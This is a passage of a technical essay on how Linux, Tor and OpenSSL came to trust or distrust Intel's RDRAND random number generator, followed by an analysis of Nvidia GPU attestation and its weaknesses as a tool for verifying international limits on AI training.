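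He clearly did not believe in the threat. The December patch was meant to "assuage the fears" of people who thought the NSA could hide a massive hack in a processor without hundreds of Intel engineers knowing. This is consistent with Mackall's point about a single engineer, which concerned much simpler sabotage, confined to the generator. A processor that could recognise the kernel's code and respond to it could probably also steal the finished keys, and rearranging the software would not stop that. Still, the change had almost no drawbacks, and it removed the main technical objection to keeping RDRAND.

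### Tor, OpenSSL and OpenBSD

The clearest mistake was in Tor, whose users have unusually good reasons to worry about the NSA. Tor hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, called relays. It encrypts traffic with OpenSSL, which can load add-ons, called engines, that hand certain jobs to special hardware. Tor had an optional setting that loaded these engines to make AES faster. On processors with RDRAND, the setting also loaded an engine that replaced OpenSSL's whole random number generator with RDRAND and discarded entropy from any other source.

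An anonymous Tor Project report, *Force disable use of RDRAND in OpenSSL when HardwareAccel is enabled*, raised the problem and cited FreeBSD's decision in its first line. On December 18, 2013, the same day as Ts'o's second patch, *Never allow OpenSSL engines to replace the RAND_SSLeay method* (Mathewson, 2013) made Tor switch back to OpenSSL's normal generator if an engine had replaced it. Mathewson wrote that even for someone who saw no likely risk in RDRAND, the right response to a new source is "never to throw away all previously used entropy sources".

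The corrected version, Tor 0.2.4.20 (Tor Project, 2013), came out days later. *Tor is released* (Dingledine, 2013) advised some users to discard their keys and make new ones. The advice applied to people who had created the long-term identity keys of a relay or a hidden service (a website reachable only through Tor) with the optional setting on, a recent OpenSSL and Intel processor, and no saved state from an earlier run. Dingledine called the random numbers "potentially poor" and did not suggest that anyone had found a weak key. Replacing the keys was a sensible precaution because nobody could have checked whether the old ones were weak.

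OpenSSL had already quietly corrected its own code. Henson's one-line change, *Don't use rdrand engine as default unless explicitly requested*, stopped the RDRAND engine from taking over when a program loaded all the engines at once. A warning on the Full Disclosure mailing list gave the affected versions as 1.0.1-beta1 to 1.0.1e. The next version, 1.0.1f, contained the fix, but coderman (2014) complained in *OpenSSL 1.0.1f* that the release made "ZERO mention" of it and that only the source code history gave a clue. Coderman, a pseudonymous contributor who had helped to diagnose the Tor problem, contrasted this with Debian and Ubuntu, which had applied the fix to their own versions and told users about it. Developers of other programs built on OpenSSL could easily have missed that their programs' keys had depended on RDRAND alone.

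OpenSSL developers separately added up to four RDRAND readings to the data that the library's normal generator hashes, so the library still benefits from the hardware. Users could still select the RDRAND engine by name. In July 2017, a user asked whether it had become the default again in version 1.1.0, and Salz (2017) answered "No" in *Is RDRAND the default engine in OpenSSL 1.1.0?*

OpenBSD, a security-focused relative of FreeBSD, also mixes sources of randomness, although the records describing this practice come from later years and do not link it to the leaks. At startup, the system loads a seed saved on disk during the previous run, "hopefully mixed with a hardware rng", according to a comment in the source code. The kernel then keeps mixing in the timing of device events. In May 2020, OpenBSD developers made it do this much more aggressively during startup, to compensate for weak seeds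 that the system cannot detect.

Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, offers each one 64 bytes of random data from the host computer. In January 2017, OpenBSD began adding these bytes to its randomness pool to help new virtual machines. The developer noted that this was less interesting on processors with RDRAND, but that older processors were still in use. The 64 bytes are more than enough to fill a 256-bit seed. They protect the virtual machine against outsiders, but whoever controls the host can know them all.

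## Why Linux came to trust the processor's numbers again

For several years after 2013, the Linux kernel mixed the processor's RDRAND numbers into its entropy pool but gave them no credit, so they did not count towards the entropy required before its own generator was treated as ready. *On Linux's Random Number Generation* (Pornin, 2019) pointed out that the source code named the NSA. From 2018, kernel developers and distributions (the projects that package Linux for users, such as Debian and Ubuntu) gradually gave the numbers full credit, and by the end of 2022 this was the standard setting.

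### Mixing and crediting

The kernel keeps a running estimate of the entropy it has collected, and the amount a source adds to this estimate is called credit. The generator becomes ready when the estimate reaches 256 bits, up from 128 before 2022. Until then, any program that calls getrandom(), a function Linux added in 2014 for secure random numbers, normally has to wait.

Credit affects when programs get their numbers, but not what is in the pool. Suppose that two seconds after starting, a new server has RDRAND's numbers and 20 bits of entropy from everything else. If RDRAND gets no credit, the kernel waits until the other sources reach the threshold. If it gets full credit, the kernel supplies numbers at once. If nobody can predict RDRAND's numbers, the wait adds no security. If somebody can, a key made at two seconds has only 20 bits of entropy against that person, while a key made after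 the wait would have been safe. The dispute was therefore about the first seconds or minutes after startup, although a key made then can stay in use for years.

### Machines that stalled at startup

Without RDRAND, the kernel's count of the randomness it had collected depended mostly on the timing of interrupts, the signals that devices send when they need the processor's attention. Torvalds wrote in 2019 that the kernel needed hundreds of interrupts before it considered the randomness sufficient. A quiet server or a virtual machine might produce very few, and if a program needed for startup called getrandom(), the machine could stall while waiting for more.

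The Debian 10 release notes warned that a machine "may hang for minutes to hours", as quoted in *RDRAND*, a thread on the forum of the privacy-focused system Whonix. Another passage in the notes, reproduced in Kicksecure's *Entropy, Randomness, /dev/random vs /dev/urandom*, advised people who had upgraded a remote machine to keep pinging it, since the arriving packets would add entropy until it could accept logins again. In Arch Linux's *crng init really slow*, a user complained that the computer appeared to hang until someone pressed a few keys.

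The kernel could not safely stop waiting for entropy. A commenter on Edge's *Problems emerge for a unified /dev/\*random* (2022) recalled that the login key on an old home storage device was also on at least 89 other devices on the internet. They had all made their keys before collecting enough entropy to make the keys different.

In 2018, Fedora, another large distribution, was using a background program that collected jitter, the tiny variations in how long a processor takes to run the same code. Ts'o criticized it for assuming that processors are too complicated to figure out, so their timing must be random. He also said that if the NSA had backdoored RDRAND, it probably knew enough about Intel's internal design to attack the jitter as well. People who used jitter to avoid RDRAND were relying on a source that had less evidence behind it and came from the same chip.

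### The 2018 option to trust the manufacturer

On July 17, 2018, Ts'o proposed a Linux kernel build option called RANDOM_TRUST_CPU. With the option on, the kernel treated its random number generator as ready once it had put the processor's numbers into the starting state. The option was off by default, and its help text warned that nobody could independently audit the hardware, so turning it on meant trusting that the manufacturer had not installed a backdoor, perhaps at a government's insistence.

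Ts'o trusted RDRAND more than jitter, but he did not simply credit it, partly for political reasons. If China began making its own processors, he did not want kernel developers to have to explain why they trusted Intel but not "a company owned and controlled by a PLA general" (the PLA is China's army). The option moved that decision to the distributions, and Ts'o wrote that he was "not sure" they would thank him.

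Several developers objected to the details. Yann Droneaud wanted the help text to explain that the setting mattered only during startup. Ts'o disagreed because numbers the manufacturer might know would keep affecting the generator afterwards. Pavel Machek then asked whether a user with a backdoored RDRAND would be safe after moving the mouse for ten seconds. Ts'o replied that it depended on whether the machine had already generated its keys for remote login. If it had, even 10,000 seconds would not help. Machek accepted this but thought users should make the choice at startup, with no option for whoever builds the kernel.

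Sandy Harris suggested partial trust. In Harris's own version, whoever built the kernel could choose how many bits to credit for each 32-bit number from the hardware, with a default of somewhere between 24 and 30. Ts'o doubted that most people could deal with "a numerical dial". Partial credit makes sense for a slightly biased source, but it does little against a backdoor. If the kernel credited 24 bits per number instead of 32, it would need six numbers rather than four to reach a threshold of 128 bits. Someone who could predict four of the numbers could also predict six, and the kernel would be ready a tiny fraction of a second later.

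Droneaud had also asked for a startup setting, so that users could overrule their distribution. Kees Cook, another kernel developer, wrote one in August, called random.trust_cpu. Ts'o (2018) sent it to Torvalds in *random fixes for 4.19-rc3*, in time for the same release as the option.

Distributions soon began turning the option on. Debian 10 did so for ordinary PC processors, to avoid the stalls. In April 2019, Ubuntu's *Set CONFIG_RANDOM_TRUST_CPU=y* made it the default in the kernels built for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, where virtual machines have few other sources of randomness. In October 2018, an Arch Linux developer had planned to leave it off after a user asked whether enabling it was right when many people distrust their processor's vendor. By September 2019, most big distributions had already turned it on, according to a request to Arch's developers titled *enable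 CONFIG_RANDOM_TRUST_CPU*.

### The stall of September 2019

That same month, a harmless efficiency improvement to a common Linux file system showed how fragile the old arrangement was. The change grouped disk requests, which also meant fewer interrupts during startup. In *Linux 5.3-rc8*, Ahmed Darwish reported that an ordinary ThinkPad laptop had begun to stall. Its processor had RDRAND, and using a separate program to feed RDRAND's numbers to the kernel solved the problem. The kernel had already been mixing in numbers from the same instruction, but without crediting them.

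Ts'o (2019), replying in *Linux 5.3-rc8*, thought the only right answer was for the bootloader, the program that loads the kernel, to supply good entropy at startup. On most PCs this would mean trusting UEFI, the manufacturer's startup firmware, and he joked that readers would laugh at the idea. Linux later added a second option, for trusting the bootloader's seed.

Torvalds chose to have the kernel collect timing variations, or jitter, itself if it would otherwise have to wait. He described the patch in *x86/random* (2019) and admitted that many people would find it distasteful, but he wanted something in place for Linux 5.4. The method usually makes the random number generator ready in about a second. Donenfeld called it "partially voodoo" in *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18* (2022) but kept it.

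This weakened the practical case for crediting RDRAND. An ordinary PC now had to wait about a second at most, whether or not its owner trusted the processor. In March 2022, Donenfeld tried to make all requests for random numbers wait until the generator was ready. Edge reported that simulated machines with several less common types of processor then hung at startup because they had no usable jitter, and that Torvalds withdrew the change. Crediting RDRAND could not have helped these machines, because they don't have the instruction.

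### Hashing every input

Until 2022, Linux still combined some of its inputs in ways weaker than hashing. Ts'o's December 2013 change had put RDRAND's number into the hash at the start, but the faster generator that Linux adopted in 2016 used XOR again. According to Valsorda's *The Linux CSPRNG Is Now Good!*, the 2016 generator combined part of its internal state with a number from the processor for every block of output.

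This brought back the worry that a processor able to see the kernel's number could choose its own number to cancel it out. Linux's method of mixing new data into its entropy pool had a similar weakness. The method was linear, so someone who knew the pool's contents could choose an input that set the whole pool to zero. Donenfeld found such an input in a few seconds on a laptop. An outsider would rarely know the pool's contents, but a malicious processor might, because it handles all of the kernel's data. For this reason, Donenfeld later called the worry about backdoors "partially justified".

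The 2022 redesign replaced these methods with a hash function called BLAKE2s. RDSEED's numbers, or RDRAND's on processors without RDSEED, now go through it like every other input. To force a particular result, the processor would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which is infeasible. If it could see all the other inputs, it might still make some results slightly more likely than others. In Donenfeld's words, the hardware's input "always only ever contributes or does nothing, but never hurts".

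Hashing still cannot add entropy to numbers that somebody knows in advance, so Donenfeld kept the trust option in March 2022.

### Trust becomes the default

Three months later, Donenfeld proposed turning it on by default, along with the option for the bootloader's seed. He had first written to the kernel maintainers of nine distributions or families of distributions, including Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and SUSE. Some distributions trusted RDRAND, some trusted the bootloader and some trusted both. The reasons for the differences were mostly historical. For example, a few maintainers had missed the arrival of the bootloader option. After a discussion Donenfeld called "rather uneventful", every major distribution had both options on.

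His strongest reasons were technical. Every input now went through the hash, and the kernel collected a lot of entropy that it never credited, so even if RDRAND returned only zeros, an attacker would have to model every other source accurately. The kernel also reseeded its generator 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds after startup, and so on, which limited how long it depended on its initial seed. People who distrusted their processor could still turn the setting off. His last reason, which he labelled "Bandwagon", was that all the distributions had chosen the setting and that Microsoft and Apple trusted the hardware too.

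The label was fair, because distributions had turned the option on to stop their users' machines from stalling, and they were no more able than the kernel developers to inspect a processor. Their agreement is good evidence that the setting caused few problems, but little evidence that the processors' random numbers can be trusted.

Donenfeld also listed reasons against the change. RDRAND could have a backdoor of the simplest kind, such as a fixed key or a small set of possible seeds. It could be defective, as AMD's generators have repeatedly been. Both the processor's numbers and the bootloader's seed are very difficult or impossible to audit. Recommending less paranoia might also make people question his integrity "as a 'security person'". He asked Ts'o in particular for an opinion and offered to abandon the patch.

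The old help text described the possibility of a government-ordered backdoor, and the option was off by default. The new text recommended turning it on "unless you have reason to mistrust your CPU", which shifted the burden of proof to users who distrusted the processor. A user can hardly have a specific reason, because a well-made backdoor leaves no trace in the output.

In November 2022, Donenfeld removed the compile-time options because almost everybody enabled them and two ways to control the same thing were confusing. Since then, the standard kernel has trusted both the processor and the bootloader unless someone adds random.trust_cpu=off or random.trust_bootloader=off at startup. Savchenko (2025), in *kernel*, described the same defaults in February.

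FreeBSD's developers did not face quite the same choice. As Donenfeld noted, a generator that schedules its inputs as Fortuna does does not need to estimate entropy, so the developers did not have to decide whether to credit the hardware's numbers with any. FreeBSD still mixes those numbers with its other sources.

### Could a hostile processor do anything anyway?

Valsorda thought the idea behind the option was confused. He wrote that turning it on amounts to the "pretty nonsensical" statement "I trust the CPU that is evaluating this statement". He also found it funny that Linux had always trusted hardware generators outside the processor, using code that ran on the processor it distrusted. He saw AMD's failures as ordinary bugs that developers should work around.

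Ard Biesheuvel, who reviewed the June 2022 change, also argued that the kernel already relies on firmware to copy its instructions into memory correctly and on the processor to carry them out as documented, so he saw no reason for faults in random number generators to "deserve special treatment". Donenfeld found it hard to imagine someone who believed that a processor had a backdoor but was still happy to compute with it or connect it to a network. He thought a realistic attacker would probably choose a part other than the generator.

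They are right that no software can protect a user from a thoroughly malicious processor. But a saboteur would prefer a method that nobody notices. A processor that gave wrong answers would risk exposure whenever somebody repeated the calculation on another machine. One built to steal keys would have to find them in memory and send them out, perhaps over a network that somebody monitors. A rigged random number generator avoids both risks, because its numbers look normal and whoever knows the secret can record encrypted traffic from far away and work out the keys later.

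Such a weakness may also be easier to deny. If researchers found that a chip drew on too few seeds, its manufacturer could call this a design error, and AMD's record would make the excuse believable. A circuit that copied keys to the network would be much harder to excuse. Even for Dual_EC_DRBG, the clearest known case, the evidence that the NSA weakened it on purpose is still incomplete. So Donenfeld's claim that attackers would probably choose something else is doubtful as a general rule. Hashing does, however, remove the particular weakness of Dual_EC_DRBG, which exposed the generator's output.

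The hostile-processor argument is therefore a good reason to keep RDRAND, but a poor reason to treat it like any other part of the chip. Everyone in the debate supported mixing its output with other sources, so the practical disagreement is over how much entropy to credit it with. Full credit seems reasonable for a typical laptop, which collects other entropy quickly. It is riskier for a server that generates a long-lived key moments after its first boot, and such a server loses very little by waiting a second or so for other sources. Those sources include jitter from the same processor, though, so waiting protects much better against a rigged generator than against a chip that is hostile throughout.

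### Dissent at ALT Linux

A developer of ALT Linux, a Russian distribution, has continued to argue against the default. In *config* (May 2022), Chikunov proposed turning on both trust options in ALT. Andrey Savchenko replied that the two sources were "not trusted in most cases" and that the options should stay off by default. When a colleague called it "a very horrible world where you cannot trust to your CPU", Savchenko answered that "the concept of trust is not binary". He would not rely on RDRAND for sensitive material, and trusted UEFI's generators even less.

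This answers Valsorda fairly well. People often trust a supplier for some purposes and not for others, and they can consistently let a processor run a web browser but refuse to make it the only source of a long-lived key. Savchenko's evidence in that exchange was mostly about defects, including one of AMD's, and a defect can affect the random number generator while the rest of the chip works correctly.

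In February 2025, Savchenko proposed that ALT's bootloaders switch off both kinds of trust for everyone. He wrote that after a recent security advisory from Google it was hard to see the processor default as anything but a backdoor, and that Intel was not much better, given the Snowden documents. His claim about Intel goes too far, since no published document shows that anyone sabotaged its generator. He conceded that machines running hundreds of containers (isolated groups of programs) might start more slowly, and suggested that their owners could remove the settings and accept somewhat weaker security.

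### Where RDRAND is the only source

Some machines cannot rely on other sources of randomness. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Cloud companies can run a customer's whole virtual machine inside one, so the customer doesn't have to trust the company. But the company's computer, the host, supplies or can observe nearly everything that reaches the virtual machine, including the timing of its disks and network. In *x86/coco*, Donenfeld (2024) concluded that RDRAND is the only source of entropy left in this setting.

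Linux developers merged a change for these machines in April 2024. At startup the kernel tries to collect 256 bits from RDRAND, and it halts if that fails. An ordinary computer would continue with other sources, but *x86/coco* calls a failure here "catastrophic" because these machines have no other sources. The check detects a generator that reports failure, but not one whose numbers the manufacturer knows. If the manufacturer is working with the host, mixing in other inputs adds no protection, because the host may know all of them. Biesheuvel's argument is strongest here, since the customer already depends on the same manufacturer to keep the host out.

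## How an AI accelerator attests to what it runs

Cloud customers also want to run AI models inside protected virtual machines, so the protection has to cover the AI accelerator, usually a GPU (graphics processing unit), as well as the main processor. Nvidia added a feature for this, Confidential Computing, to its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and has kept it in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. Customers can use a GPU's attestation report to check the chip before they send it a valuable model, and proposals for verifying AI agreements would give an inspector the same kind of report.

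### From the fused key to the signed report

The best independent account of the process is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. They reconstructed the H100's process from Nvidia's patents, talks and forum answers. They also studied the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, the software through which a computer controls the GPU, and intercepted the driver's messages to the chip.

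During manufacture, each GPU gets its own private signing key, burned into microscopic fuses. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, neither the firmware nor the host computer ever has access to this key. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. The key and the unchangeable startup code around it form the GPU's root of trust, which starts the chain of checks on everything loaded later.

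When the GPU starts, it loads its firmware in stages and checks Nvidia's signature on each stage before running it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper, explains that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The chip also measures (hashes) the firmware. It combines these measurements with its fused secret to make a second key, the attestation key, and uses the fused key to sign a certificate for it. The attestation key then signs the reports.

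Besides the GPU's report, a customer needs one from the server's main processor, because that processor gives the GPU its work. Nvidia therefore requires an Intel or AMD processor with a trusted execution environment, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV. The customer's virtual machine runs inside this environment, and the processor signs a report with a measurement of the software the virtual machine loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a remote customer checking the two reports together.

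To check the GPU, software inside the virtual machine first collects a chain of five certificates. They cover, in order, the attestation key, the individual GPU, the authority that registered it, the GPU model and Nvidia's root, and each certificate authenticates the one before it. The software replaces the root certificate supplied by the driver with its own copy, because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

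The software then sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes the nonce and 64 measurement records. The nonce prevents a dishonest operator from recording a good report and presenting it again after changing the firmware. This works only if the operator cannot predict the nonce, so attestation also depends on the verifier having a good random number generator.

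Finally, the software compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes and signs for each version of the driver and firmware. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls these values "golden" measurements. Customers can do the comparison themselves or send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed verdict. If the measurements match, the customer can put the GPU into its ready state and send the key that decrypts the model.

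Gu and colleagues could not inspect much of this directly because most of the components are closed. Nvidia engineers said in a talk that one controller in the GPU produces the reports, but the company's patents describe a different one doing so. In confidential mode, 1,042 of the roughly 4.2 million register locations that the researchers read from the host still returned data, and no public document explains what they all do. The researchers also found that a malicious host could see details of some management commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. They could not tell how well Nvidia protects CUDA, the platform on which nearly all AI programs for its GPUs run.

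Their analysis is more independent than the 2012 review of Intel's random number generator, but neither could show that the chips on sale match their design.

### Who has to be honest and competent

Confidential Computing replaces trust in the cloud company with trust in a longer list of people and companies.

| Party | What it contributes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chip designers | Circuits that guard the fused key and measure the firmware | The key leaks, or the chip reports a false measurement |
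| The factories, and whoever loads the keys | Chips that match the design, each with a secret key | Someone alters the circuits or keeps copies of the keys |
| Nvidia's firmware developers, and the staff who hold its signing keys | Signed firmware | The chip accepts flawed or backdoored firmware and measures it correctly |
| Nvidia's certificate authority | Certificates for genuine GPUs | Another device passes as an Nvidia GPU |
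| The operators of Nvidia's attestation services | Reference values, revocation checks and optional verdicts | Bad firmware counts as good, or a stolen key stays valid |
| Microchip, on boards that use its security controller | An extra check on the first firmware to load | The GPU's own check is the only one left |
| Intel or AMD | The processor, its firmware, its keys and the checks on its reports | An unprotected virtual machine passes as a protected one |
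| Authors of the software in the virtual machine | The GPU driver and the program that checks the reports | The program skips a check or accepts a wrong answer |

A serious failure in almost any row is enough to make a false report look true, whereas a random number generator that mixes several sources can still produce unpredictable output when one of them is bad.

Intel's service checks the processor and Nvidia's checks the GPU, so Intel describes the two verifiers as independent. They are independent of each other, but each company is checking its own product. Customers who compare the GPU's measurements with the reference values themselves don't rely on Nvidia's verifier, but they still rely on Nvidia for those values.

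Matching the reference values shows only that the GPU loaded the firmware Nvidia published. If that firmware contains a backdoor, the values still match. It is also not always clear what the measurements cover. A user who had worked out the main steps of the process still had to ask on Nvidia's forum, in a thread titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

For a treaty, the nationality of the companies matters too. An American inspector checking a Chinese data center full of Nvidia GPUs might trust Nvidia, Intel and AMD. A Chinese inspector checking an American one would have to believe that the US government had not persuaded or ordered any of the three to help it cheat, which would be hard to believe after the 2013 disclosures. Nvidia also collects the internet address and unique identity of each GPU whose owner uses its attestation service, and a government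 may not want an American company to have a partial inventory of its AI chips.

### What the report leaves out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the verdict on a GPU, including the driver and startup firmware versions, whether the measurements matched the reference values, and whether the nonce matched. Together with the certificates, these fields establish that a particular, genuine GPU has loaded particular software. The processor's report adds what the virtual machine loaded at launch.

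A treaty on AI training would need to establish other things, above all how much training took place and on what model. Suppose it limited training runs to 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A company with 10,000 attested GPUs, each doing a useful 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The GPUs' attested measurements would be the same whether the company stopped after 20 days or continued for 60.

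Requesting attestation more often would not solve this. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. An inspector could instead send a new nonce every hour, but the responses would show only that the same firmware was still loaded.

Attestation could still support another way of checking training. If the virtual machine contained a training program that the inspector had reviewed, the processor's report could show that this program was the one that started. The program could then count the operations, hash the model at intervals and sign a record of both. The inspector would rely on the program for the facts about training, and on attestation to show that nobody had swapped the program.

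In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. The first uses security features built into the chips, including Confidential Computing, to make the chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. They think this layer could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error when checking a developer's claims. But they list "unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges", with untrusted suppliers as an example. One open problem is how to establish what an AI program is doing, and where its model and data are, if its developer has deliberately disguised it. Verifying all the system software underneath would not solve this.

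The logs would also cover only the computing that a developer declares. Owners can run their GPUs with confidential mode off, which may leave no logs to check, and they may have other GPUs that the inspector doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. An inspector needs that search as well as the logs, because accurate logs from 10,000 GPUs wouldn't reveal another 10,000 training the forbidden model elsewhere.

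*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND report which found that the H100 GPU's performance counters already track arithmetic operations and traffic between chips. Engineers use these counters to find out why a program is slow. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to measure training, but Ansari considers it the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because firmware can access the counters and they were designed for debugging.

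A more immediate conflict concerns the performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia turns them off in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing, which is what an inspector would want to know. A separate mode for developers keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, so they could again reveal the customer's activity. A meter for treaties would probably need its own protected counter, whose total the chip could sign without exposing finer details.

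### Ansari's readiness ratings

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms that could help govern AI and rated each on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are ideas without a clear way to build them.

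Remote attestation is rated as near-term if it builds on the commercial systems that cloud companies already use, but as requiring R&D if it has to resist a state with physical access to the chips. Customers can already buy attestation, but the near-term rating seems reasonable because Ansari's category also includes licences that a regulator would have to renew to keep a chip running, which is a much bigger step than reporting a firmware version.

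Three other mechanisms that a treaty on training might use all require R&D:

- using trusted execution environments to prove facts about a workload, for example that a safety test ran or that training stayed below a limit
- counting operations on the chip
- keeping records of training that an inspector can check by repeating parts of it

Ansari quotes an earlier judgment by Heim and colleagues that detailed checking of workloads is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", though they thought the technology was getting closer. For counting done on the chip itself, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for leading chip companies to develop the technology and 4 more years before enough of the new chips are in use, a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

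Ansari based these ratings on a review of published work and chose the more conservative rating where sources disagreed. They seem about right for attestation, because products available today establish identity and firmware but have gaps in metering, workload checks and physical security. However, one of Ansari's reasons is out of date.

### From one GPU to a rack

Ansari calls scale "the central limitation" of Nvidia's system and says, citing an older report, that confidential computing does not yet support work spread over several GPUs. This was already wrong when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026. Nertney and Mandakolathur had described a mode for Hopper servers in August 2025 that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one protected virtual machine. According to Nvidia's announcement, attestation covers the eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them.

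A significant weakness of Hopper's version is that it doesn't encrypt traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, although it does encrypt traffic between the main processor and the GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory either.

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, but the feature reached customers later than the chips. The release notes for version 580 of Nvidia's driver listed confidential mode on the B200, a Blackwell GPU, for one GPU at a time. In a forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that an eight-GPU B200 system worked with version 590. Nvidia's table of supported hardware now lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

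Nvidia announced Vera Rubin NVL72 at the CES trade show in 2026. VentureBeat reported that it was the first system to extend this protection to a whole rack. According to Nvidia's product page, it combines 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them into a single security domain.

Frontier training still takes far more chips than one rack holds. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of AI chips running for several months. A run on 7,200 GPUs would use 900 eight-GPU Blackwell servers or 100 Rubin racks, and an inspector would have to check each one. The inspector would also need to know that they were all working on the declared training run, and that no undeclared machines had joined over the data center's network. A weaker version of Ansari's point therefore still holds, because attesting every part of a cluster does not establish either of these things. The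 R&D rating for checking workloads would probably still apply even if Nvidia extended the protection to whole data centers, since the reports still would not show what the GPUs were training.

### Keys taken from fully updated machines

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced an attack on the processor's half of the process. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. The machines were fully up to date, and Intel's own system rated them as trusted. The equipment used to observe data passing between a processor and its memory cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

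With an extracted key, the researchers could sign false reports that passed as genuine. They also took secret signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD server processor, even though AMD had added a defence against related attacks. They wrote in a 2026 summary that the results affected nearly all server-based trusted execution environments on the market. The announcement came only weeks after two other attacks (The Hacker News, 2025).

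An operator can therefore pass Nvidia's attestation without protecting anything. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as if it were their own, then ran GPU workloads without protection. They did not need to extract a key from the GPU. Software outside any protected environment was handling the Nvidia report, and the false report from the main processor hid this.

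Engineers are working to tie the two reports together more tightly. The IETF's draft specification *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (May 2026) describes how to bind an Intel processor, its virtual machine and Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud so that nobody can substitute one part for another. This would help against borrowed GPU reports, but much less if the key that signs the processor's report had been stolen.

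Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim that their products stop physical attacks of this kind. Neither company plans a fix, according to SC Media. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory, so a fix would probably require new chips. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Nvidia's position is harder to reconcile with the result. In its white paper, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its protection but promises to protect against "basic" ones, such as devices attached to the connections between chips, including the connection to the main processor's memory. Chuang and colleagues carried out this kind of attack with second-hand equipment. But Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD to protect the main processor's memory, and they do not promise to stop such attacks.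 Customers who read only Nvidia's white paper could easily believe they had a protection that nobody provides.

### Why cloud customers can accept this and inspectors cannot

Leaving out physical attacks is fairly reasonable for a product meant for cloud customers. A large cloud company guards its data centers and controls who can touch the servers. It would lose far more business from a scandal than it would gain by stealing one customer's model. Customers worry more about hackers, other customers on the same machine, and administrators with remote access, and Confidential Computing helps protect against all three. Customers who don't trust one company's data centers can rent from another company.

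An inspector checking a rival state's data center is in a much worse position. The prover owns the building and employs the guards. Its engineers can spend months on one server and practise on spare ones, and a government can order them to keep quiet. The inspector can't move the work to a more trustworthy company, because the inspection is meant to find out what this one is doing.

The two cases also differ in who wants the report to be accurate. A cloud customer's secrets are in the protected environment, so the customer wants an accurate report and has good reason to check it carefully. In treaty verification, the prover normally owns both the machine and the secrets. If the prover is cheating, it wants a false report to pass, and nobody on site has an interest in keeping the attestation key safe.

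Nvidia's newest option, Confidential Bare Metal, is also meant for cloud customers. The Chinese news site Sina (2026) reported that Nvidia introduced it on October 21, 2026, to let AI developers run their models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers. According to Nvidia's product page, developers operate and verify these servers themselves and keep the data center's owner from seeing inside. This helps a company worried about theft, but it gives an outside inspector no new way to see what the developer is doing.

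Some cryptocurrency networks are a closer parallel to a treaty. Anyone can join them with a computer in any location if it passes attestation, so other users rely on the hardware because they do not trust its owner. Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of several such systems. In one, a dishonest operator could have profited undetected from other people's transactions. Since then, several networks have begun to require evidence that a processor is in a secure data center, or to accept only processors known to be in safe places. A treaty would need a location other than the prover's own data center that both sides consider safe.

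Ansari sorts adversaries with physical access to the chips into commercial companies, well-funded groups and states, and argues that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof. It should be enough if cheating costs companies and groups more than complying, and if tampering by a state leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, much as in nuclear inspections. Ansari doubts that even a state could open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat.

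This is a sensible standard, but the results of Chuang and colleagues make it harder to meet. They describe their attack as affordable for hobbyists, so cost would not deter a company, let alone a state. An attacker can also use a stolen key to sign reports for machines other than the one it came from, which weakens the argument that physical attacks do not scale. A register of every processor and GPU would partly restore that argument, because an inspector would notice if a thousand servers used the same identity. But a report signed with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one, so inspectors would need seals, cameras or regular access inside the prover's data center to find evidence of tampering on the servers themselves.

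## Why attestation cannot be mixed the way random numbers can

Mixing let Linux developers use RDRAND without first settling whether Intel was honest. Inspectors can't make attestation reliable the same way, by combining reports from several chips they only half trust. They need a true statement, and a false statement remains false when it is combined with true ones.

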